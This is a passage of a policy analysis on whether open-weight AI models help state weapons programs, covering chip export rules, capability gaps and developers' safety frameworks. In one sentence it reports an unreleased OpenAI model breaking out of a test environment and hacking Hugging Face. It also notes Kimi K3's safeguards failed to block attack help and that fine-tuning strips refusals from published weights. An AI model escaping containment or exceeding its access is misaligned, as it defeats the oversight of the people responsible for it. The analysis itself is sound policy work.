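A computer normally holds all of a model's weights in memory while the model runs, so the size of the weights determines the minimum memory it needs. A model with 13 billion weights, like the one behind ChatBIT, takes 26 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. It fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, they take up 1,400 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the institute would need at least 18 of them. At 8 bits per weight, it would need at least 35. The real numbers are somewhat higher because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Data centers usually install these chips in servers of eight, so the institute would want three to five servers, or a few more if many people used the model at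 once.

An institute willing to accept slow answers could do without such chips, because some ordinary servers can hold 1.4 TB in standard memory and run the model on general-purpose processors.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for several years Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies built data centers in Southeast Asia to provide computing power to customers in China. BIS responded in November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), which also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers public comments.

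The rule requires a chip supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives certain companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and National Law Review puts its TPP at 15,832. A data center therefore crosses the limit of 12 million TPP with its 758th H100, or with its 334th B200, a newer Nvidia chip.

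"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use. The supplier has to obtain evidence of the data center's customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data center won't provide that evidence, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a company in a restricted country. Morrison Foerster adds that it applies if a data center changes its use of the chips after buying them.

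BIS also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Thailand is a US treaty ally, so the requirement also burdens friendly states.

The list of restricted countries follows American arms embargoes and is a poor guide to which states have weapons programs. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows Haiti and the Central African Republic on the list. India, which has nuclear weapons, is not on it.

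### What fits under the limit

A data center could give Chinese companies 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. Ignoring working memory, those chips could hold 21 copies of a model with 2.8 trillion weights at 8 bits, or 42 copies at 4 bits. Each copy can serve many people at once, so the threshold would barely limit an institute whose scientists wanted to ask the model questions.

The institute could probably alter the model within the same limit. LoRA, the fine-tuning method described in connection with ChatBIT, needs only modestly more memory than running the model. Retraining every weight takes much more, because the computer must also track how each weight is changing. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight, or about 45 TB for the largest model here. That would take 560 H100s, which is still below the threshold.

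The limit starts to matter when a state trains a new model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which 757 chips would need just under four months to supply. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old Diffusion Rule, would take the same chips more than four years at full speed, which chips rarely reach. The November rule therefore mainly restricts training very large models and running services with very many users. This fits the administration's aim, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), of limiting China's use of American chips to train its best models.

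The threshold could also constrain a weapons program that wanted to run thousands of automated agents day and night, because that takes more computing power than having staff ask the model questions.

Other US rules apply to smaller amounts of computing power. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence for chips going to a data center if a company from a restricted country was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. A front company for the institute could avoid this by renting 35 chips in a large data center. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS also warned suppliers that training AI models for companies in arms-embargoed countries could be a sign of work on weapons of mass destruction. That warning helps only if the supplier or the data center finds out who the customer is, which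 is hard because a front company that wants a few dozen chips looks much like a start-up.

National Law Review points out that the rule also does not cover data centers in the United States, because the chips inside them have not been exported.

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to exempt the provision of computing capacity from export rules, much as it had exempted remote access to software. BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which the House passed in January 2026 but which has not become law. A data-center operator could cite the past exemption and the bill in a lawsuit.

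Enforcement has been slow even for the older rules on physical shipments. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. US agencies were still investigating in November 2026.

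### Chips already within reach

China doesn't depend on foreign data centers to run a downloaded model. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. The H200 has considerably more memory than the H100, so an institute would need fewer of them. Chinese companies have also obtained newer chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by Reuters, said their overseas subsidiaries had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale".

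Huawei and other Chinese companies also design their own AI chips, which the US government has tried to restrict too. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) says guidance from May 2025 amounts to a worldwide ban on using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A Chinese military laboratory has no reason to comply with that, even if a bank in Frankfurt might.

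A poorer state under heavy sanctions has fewer options, but it needs only a few servers, and five would fit in a van. Chip controls can keep such a state from building a large AI industry and might delay its use of a particular model by some months, but they are unlikely to prevent that use indefinitely.

### Laboratory skill

A scientist who gets a good answer from a model still has to carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners carry out laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five biology tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive. The tasks stood in for the stages of producing a virus. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance.

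The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet with the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

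Access to the models seems to have helped with some parts of the work. In the group with access, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with access also got further through most of the procedures. After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis of all five tasks and estimated that access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that access made success less likely, to 2.62.

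So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference to completing the whole sequence. Since more than nine in ten people in each group failed to do so, it is better evidence that laboratory work stays hard for beginners even with good equipment and plenty of written advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

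The participants also had an easier task than an amateur working alone would. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and materials, and did not test whether they could set up a laboratory, buy supplies or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### From beginners to a weapons institute

This trial may understate how much models could add to a weapons program, because most of the participants failed at techniques that an institute's staff use every day. A beginner's main obstacle may be a lack of manual skill, which a better explanation does little to fix. An institute's staff already have that skill, so a useful suggestion from a model is more likely to lead to a result.

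Specialists can also get more out of a model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognize wrong answers and ask more precise questions, while beginners may not know what to ask next. In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong supplies for one of the tasks. An experienced biologist might have caught such mistakes before losing a week of work.

The trial can't show whether these advantages outweigh the fact that specialists have less to learn from a model. Measuring uplift to a state program would require comparing experienced teams with and without a model on unfamiliar problems, probably over many months. The teams would need to be free to consult colleagues, which participants in this trial were not, and the models would need to be current. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate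 of the worst that frontier models could do.

A lack of skill can still hold back a state that is new to a field. In the early 2000s Libya bought nuclear equipment and weapon-design documents from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but it was far from having a weapon when it gave up the program in December 2003. Its engineers lacked the experience and industry to make much use of the documents. A capable model might have explained some of what they didn't understand, so states with money but little expertise may gain the most from published weights. Even with that help, Libya would have had to build and run the plants.

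### Teaching, materials and tests

Governments sometimes try to deny expertise to particular countries. In 2016 the UN Security Council required UN member states to prevent specialized teaching of North Koreans that could help the country's nuclear or missile programs, including in advanced physics and computer simulation. A North Korean engineer with a few servers can now study both subjects with an open-weight model. The ban still keeps that engineer out of foreign laboratories, where students learn by working beside experienced people, but it withholds less of what a lecturer or tutor would teach.

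A model cannot replace materials. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers and requires its other members to accept international inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, generally wants all of a buyer's nuclear facilities to be inspected before its members sell to a state outside those five. In 2008 it exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and never joined, received no exemption. Because each sale needs a willing exporter, supplier governments can favor one state over another for political reasons, as a developer might wish to do with a model.

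Controls on chemical and biological materials are looser than those on nuclear materials. More than 40 governments coordinate their export rules through the Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. But hospitals, breweries and fertilizer plants need some of the same equipment and chemicals as a weapons program, so officials have to judge what a buyer intends, and a state can disguise its purchases. Material controls probably give a developer more reassurance about nuclear weapons than about biological ones.

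Testing can expose a weapons program even when nobody can stop it. An international network of monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, and other governments responded with sanctions. Laboratory experiments and computer simulations leave no such signal, and a good AI model could tempt weapons designers to rely more on simulation. Simulation could not fully replace testing, because it is only as reliable as the measurements it is based on.

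These restrictions all work outside the model, through suppliers, teachers and inspectors who can treat one country differently from another. They have the least effect on a state like China, which designs its own AI chips, trains its own weapons scientists, and already has nuclear weapons and the results of past tests. A developer estimating how much its published model would help such a state should assume that the state can run the model, alter it and act on its advice. If a state has no fissile material or established laboratory, the developer could reasonably expect the same model to help it less, as long as other governments keep it from getting them.

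## What does one developer's restraint achieve when others publish comparable models?

A developer that withholds a model denies a state only the help that the state could not get from another public model or from one of its own. A release's marginal risk comes from that extra help, and is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Suppose a weapons institute would need 24 months to solve a design problem without AI, 20 months with the best public model and 19 months with a new one. Withholding the new model would delay the institute by only one month, because it can already save four months with the public one.

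Marginal risk differs between states because their alternatives differ. China's developers train models near the frontier, and its military may have access to unpublished versions. A state without such developers depends on what others release, so the same new model could add nothing to China's capabilities and a great deal to that state's. A release can also add risk without being more capable. A model that matched Kimi K3's capabilities on one H100 chip instead of at least 18 would help a poor state that could not obtain 18.

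The argument that one more model adds little risk becomes risky itself when every developer relies on it. If ten developers in turn publish models that each help weapons programs slightly more than the last, each can honestly claim to have added little, but the help available to those programs keeps growing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. These scores are uncertain, and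 Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes its central estimate for GPT-5.5.

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the lag on the same index has been roughly three to seven months, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The newsletter considers the index an incomplete measure of the lag because the tests use simple, standardized setups. In coding tests, for instance, models work without the purpose-built tools they trained with.

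*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a narrower set of skills in two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. In most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

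AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such exercises. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. However, AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It also cautions that its results do not show whether open models will match the unusually large advances it saw in April 2026 in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

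The lag depends on the subject and the test. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. Open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

None of these figures measures uplift to a weapons program, and AISI says readers cannot infer other capabilities from its cyber results. An open model could trail closed models by four months on average but by years on a skill that a closed model learned from its developer's unpublished experiments.

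An open model could also be more useful than a hosted one, because the hosted one may refuse to answer. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model repository. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Hugging Face defended itself with an open model of Chinese origin. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the safeguards on hosted models prevented that kind of security work. A weapons institute whose requests were refused might also choose an open model, even if it were several months older than the hosted ones.

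### Kimi K3 and the same problem in reverse

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. It scored 57 at launch on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests. Rogin and Frankel note that this was three points behind the best closed American model and six ahead of GLM-5.2.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In one test, which used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, it could not complete the hardest levels. A model can therefore score close to the frontier on a general index and still be far behind on a dangerous skill. The testers also found that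 Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Chinese developers that publish their models' weights have the same trouble controlling which states use them as Meta had with Llama. Moonshot cannot supply Kimi K3 to Pakistan, a close partner of China, without also supplying it to India, and a physicist at an American weapons laboratory can download it as easily as one in Beijing. Other Chinese developers also publish their weights. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that on August 13 Alibaba published a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights and DeepSeek published the final version of V4 Pro.

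Companies and developers in the United States and its partner countries already use Chinese models heavily. According to Rogin and Frankel, these models handled close to 60% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one of Moonshot's. Developers in Japan and Singapore have built national language models on Chinese weights, including a version of Singapore's Sea-Lion based on Qwen.

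An American developer that withholds a model about as capable as Kimi K3 denies little to China, whose companies made Kimi K3, or to any other state that can run it.

### Washington's debate over Chinese models

US officials have considered restricting Chinese models, mostly for reasons that have little to do with weapons programs. They worry about propaganda, hidden flaws that someone could trigger later, and dependence on Chinese technology. They also accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation and says developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

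One proposal was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On July 22, after Kimi K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that distilled American models on an industrial scale.

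The Commerce Department's Entity List requires a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a listed company. Someone who downloads the company's published weights sends it none of these. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), relaying reporting by Axios, therefore overstates the list's usual legal effect when it describes the list as a way to block American access to a company's technology without a licence. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) has been on the list since January 2025 and has kept publishing models that Americans can download. A listing may still deter cautious customers, and Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with the company at all.

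The administration was divided. Rogin and Frankel report that Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, favored a harsher approach, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly more sympathetic to keeping Chinese models available. On July 24 Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, published a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on them. The signatories, who eventually included OpenAI and Google, argued that open models keep customers from depending on one supplier and let more people find and fix flaws. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, opposed a ban and proposed that a federal agency test every model for safety, wherever it came from.

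*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer in response to the distillation complaints. On November 20, two Republican House committee chairmen were still asking for restrictions much narrower than a general ban. Their report recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Homeland Security order already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

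In early December, the measures closest to becoming law concerned hardware. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense bill. By then, particular government users faced restrictions and pressure on the supply of chips was growing, but there was apparently no general ban on using Chinese open models.

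Even a general ban would apply only to people under American jurisdiction. It could stop a bank in Ohio from using Kimi K3, but not a laboratory in Iran, and it would barely affect Chinese laboratories. The only weapons program it could restrict is the American one, because the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons work under federal contracts. Keeping the model out of those laboratories may be a reasonable precaution against hidden flaws, but it would not deny a capability to an adversary.

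### Beijing's debate over its own models

The Chinese government, unlike Washington, could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It did not stop the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and Webster (2026) infers from this in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable. He writes that the government wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them. In a speech on July 17, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable.

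Open release has brought China goodwill, foreign users and attention from investors. It also suits companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open release, because the state already watches domestic networks closely, but he thinks the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks on Chinese interests could end it. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, similarly said that China may find open models too dangerous to release as they approach the cyber and biological risks of systems like Mythos.

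The export controls that two Chinese ministries proposed in October are the clearest sign so far of a move toward restriction, although they may have little effect on open release. Under the draft, a model would require a licence if it met any one of the three technical thresholds. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with at least two trillion weights, including Kimi K3, and finds that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 training operations. The largest had used about a fifth of that.

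The draft exempts anything already public, so Kimi K3's weights would remain available. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Companies could also build smaller models to avoid the size condition. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on a model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says it performs like models three or four times that size. GLM-5.4 would need a licence only if it met another condition, such as ranking in the global top ten.

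The ministries have also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases of later models, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Under that provision, the ministries would learn what companies were publishing without necessarily stopping much of it. If they dropped it, they could refuse a public release and license the same weights to chosen countries. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope of the controls as unsettled. On December 3, after the comment period had closed, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

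### Whether a lead of months is worth having

Restraint is pointless for capabilities that are already public. It may also achieve little when a developer has a better model, because open models may soon match it. If a weapons program needs a capability that closed models reach in January and open ones reach in July, withholding the closed models' weights delays the program by six months at most, which matters little in an effort that takes a decade. Meanwhile, universities and companies in friendly countries go without the model or choose a Chinese one.

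But the gap exists largely because the leading American developers keep their best weights private. If one of them published its best model, the gap would close that day, and every competitor could build on the model without distilling it through false accounts. A developer therefore can't treat the arrival of comparable models as a fixed date, because its choice affects how soon they appear.

The gap can also widen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says better safeguards against distillation have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but the new American rule on rented chips could delay it until 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if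 it loses all access to computing abroad. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) expect the effects to vary by company. One of them, Paul Triolo, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

These delays might not last. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data and is looking for computing power in Europe. Still, a developer can do something to slow its imitators if it hosts its model, but not once it has published the weights.

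The value of a few months' delay depends on how others can use the time. AISI calls the gap "preparation time", because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair software flaws before attackers get an equivalent model without safeguards. Defenders can do less to prepare for weapons programs. Health agencies might use the time to improve tests for a pathogen or stock a vaccine, but governments have no similar way to protect cities from a nuclear weapon, so for nuclear programs the benefit is mostly the delay itself.

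Restraint matters most when a model has a capability that no public model is close to matching. An average lag of four months is a poor guide to how long others would take to reproduce an unusual skill, particularly if it came from data they do not have. To find out whether its model has such a lead, a developer would have to compare it with the best public models on weapons-related tasks, after fine-tuning all of them to be as dangerous as possible. If its own model were clearly ahead, withholding the weights could deny real help to a state that cannot train a comparable model. China might lose less, because its own developers could be working on the same capability and its government would not have to wait for them to publish.

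## How do developers' written thresholds treat states and open release?

A developer that compares its model with the best public ones must still decide how much help is too much, and for whom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published such limits. None of their documents names a country whose weapons program counts for more or less than another's. They mostly use skill and money to describe the people a model might help, so a state program counts only if it fits that description.

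### How Anthropic stopped mentioning state programs

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on July 8, 2026. It has two chemical and biological thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

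The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a "well-resourced team" could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top universities. Millions of dollars is a small budget for a national weapons program. The description also fits some non-state groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had money and trained scientists.

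Anthropic used to be more explicit about states. On March 31, 2025, version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could substantially increase the ability of "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons. Crossing it would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3, the protections Anthropic was then preparing for its more capable models. The threshold applied equally to programs in allied and hostile countries.

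When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it replaced the reference to state programs with "threat actors", and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. The new threshold covered only novel chemical and biological weapons, and no longer nuclear or radiological ones. Three months later Anthropic adopted the present wording about scarce specialists. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to companies' documents, Anthropic described this as a clarification and not a substantive revision.

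The May wording could still change the result for some models. For example, a model might let a capable team finish a novel weapon in half the time but be unable to stand in for a leading specialist. That model might have crossed the February threshold, which required significant help, but not the May one. Anthropic also made the threshold stricter in one respect. In February it had in mind damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas the current version covers comparable damage.

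The policy also attaches weaker obligations to CB-2 than the 2025 version attached to state programs. If a model crosses the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the whole industry go further and make models hard to misuse even for well-resourced actors, but says it cannot commit to that alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

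Anthropic mentions states in a separate threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. It recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields this threshold covers, but for now it evaluates only AI research.

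Anthropic adds that actors bound by a credible safety regime for the whole industry would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. The security it recommends at CB-2 depends on the strongest plausible threat actors outside such a regime. These passages might lead a developer to trust one state's companies more than another's, but based on whether the companies had joined the regime rather than whether their state was an ally or an adversary.

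### Skilled teams and weapons that already exist

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of its approach. The framework sets two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to novices trying to create known threats. OpenAI describes the danger as more frequent terror attacks "by non-state actors", so this threshold is not aimed at government weapons programs.

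OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can make a regulated or novel biological agent from start to finish without human intervention. The expert could work for a government, and OpenAI doesn't distinguish between governments.

The wording of OpenAI's "High" threshold leaves a lot to judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that "High" could mean a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. The difference matters most for open weights, because a company that underestimates the share of novices cannot withdraw the weights once they are released.

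The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, has two CBRN levels. One covers severe harm, and the other, new in this version, covers harm that is significant but not severe. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, both concern low- to medium-resourced actors. A poor state might fit that description, but a major power's weapons program would not.

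These three developers' thresholds largely leave out help for experts making existing weapons, which a state might want. If chemists at a government institute used a model to produce an existing chemical weapon faster, for example, their work would fall outside both of Anthropic's thresholds and most likely both of OpenAI's, because the chemists aren't novices and the weapon isn't novel. It would also fall outside Google's if the institute were well funded.

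This gap may already matter. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 and could give specific information that saves even experts substantial time. Saving experts' time is uplift to a state program, but it does not count toward CB-1, which is about beginners. It counts toward CB-2 only if the model can do work that would otherwise require a leading specialist.

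Meta comes closest to covering the chemists. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, has three chemical and biological outcomes:

- CB 1 is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill.
- CB 2 is the spread of high-impact weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled actors. One scenario is a well-resourced group that obtains such a weapon and scales up production.
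- CB 3 is the development of novel biological weapons by a group with extensive resources.

Meta says it considered both state and non-state actors, but it defines the outcomes by the actor's skill and resources. A state institute making a known weapon could fall under one of these outcomes, CB 2.

Meta's thresholds cover only "net new" outcomes, meaning those the actor could not bring about on the same scale or at the same cost without general-purpose AI. OpenAI has a very similar rule, partly based on Meta's. If a state can already make a weapon in quantity, a model that helps it make the same weapon adds little that is net new, unless it makes production much cheaper or larger. The rule therefore gives less weight to established programs than to new ones, but it treats allies' and adversaries' established programs alike.

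Nuclear weapons get less attention. Meta has not yet set a nuclear threshold because it considers access to materials a bigger obstacle than access to expert information. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for research. Its description includes a model that significantly accelerates the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", a condition that hardly fits a country with a declared arsenal.

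If a model had that ability, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with US government officials, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. This gives one state, the US, a say in how the company responds. Those officials would be unlikely to object to uplift to American nuclear laboratories, though OpenAI might still take it into account.

### What each developer requires before publishing weights

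Anthropic has no separate test for open release. It has never published the weights of its Claude models, and its policy treats outsiders' access to weights as theft. But the policy recommends that at CB-2, a developer should be able to argue that even well-resourced actors are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by obtaining or modifying the model. Publishing the weights would let anyone do both, so a developer could hardly follow this recommendation and publish such a model unless its safeguards survived modification.

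Google leaves more room for open release. Once a model reaches a CBRN level, Google must judge that its deployment safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It must also either secure the weights adequately or judge that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This wording would allow Google to publish a model that had reached a CBRN level. Google says such assessments will often be partly subjective, and it gives no rule for weighing one country's benefit against another's risk.

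Meta has the most detailed requirements for published weights. If it might release a model's weights, it first trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do. It also assumes that attackers can continue training the published model. If Meta publishes a model it previously hosted, it will update its risk report.

Meta's safeguards may not be able to pass the extra testing. When a model exceeds the "moderate" risk level, Meta wants evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Its example pass mark is 80% refusals or safe answers on a biological test, and 40% under a range of typical attacks. Such scores could be reasonable evidence about a hosted model, but a user can fine-tune published weights to remove the refusals, so a good score would be weak evidence that the safeguards work against the attacker Meta has assumed.

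In its first version, the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the model was essential to it. Meta now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute", a lower threshold that more models would meet. The consequences are also less strict. Under the first version, Meta would not release a model rated "high" and would stop developing one rated "critical". Under the 2026 version, it can go ahead in both cases if it shows that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Its treatment of states hardly changed, and the sentence about state and non-state actors is almost the same in both versions.

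OpenAI applies the same thresholds to open-weight and hosted models but adjusts its tests to the access outsiders will have. If it plans to release a model's weights, its tests include fine-tuning.

| Developer and version | State programs | Countries named or excluded | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Absent from CB-1 and CB-2; "top-tier states" appear under automated research | None | No separate test |
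| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | "High" concerns non-state actors; "Critical" concerns any expert | None, though US officials advise on nuclear risk | Same thresholds, with fine-tuning before the test |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN levels concern low- to medium-resourced actors | None | Allowed if benefits outweigh risks and safeguards are acceptable |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | Considered, but outcomes depend on skill and resources | None | Same thresholds, with extra training before the test |

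Anthropic and OpenAI both measure uplift against a fixed point in the past. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a hypothetical team with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's baseline for "High" is a hypothetical novice with the tools of 2021. The thresholds therefore do not rise each time another company publishes a stronger model. This guards against a series of releases that each add only a little uplift but together add a lot.

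The developers can still consider other companies' models when they decide how to respond to a model that crosses a threshold. If such a comparison plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

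### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

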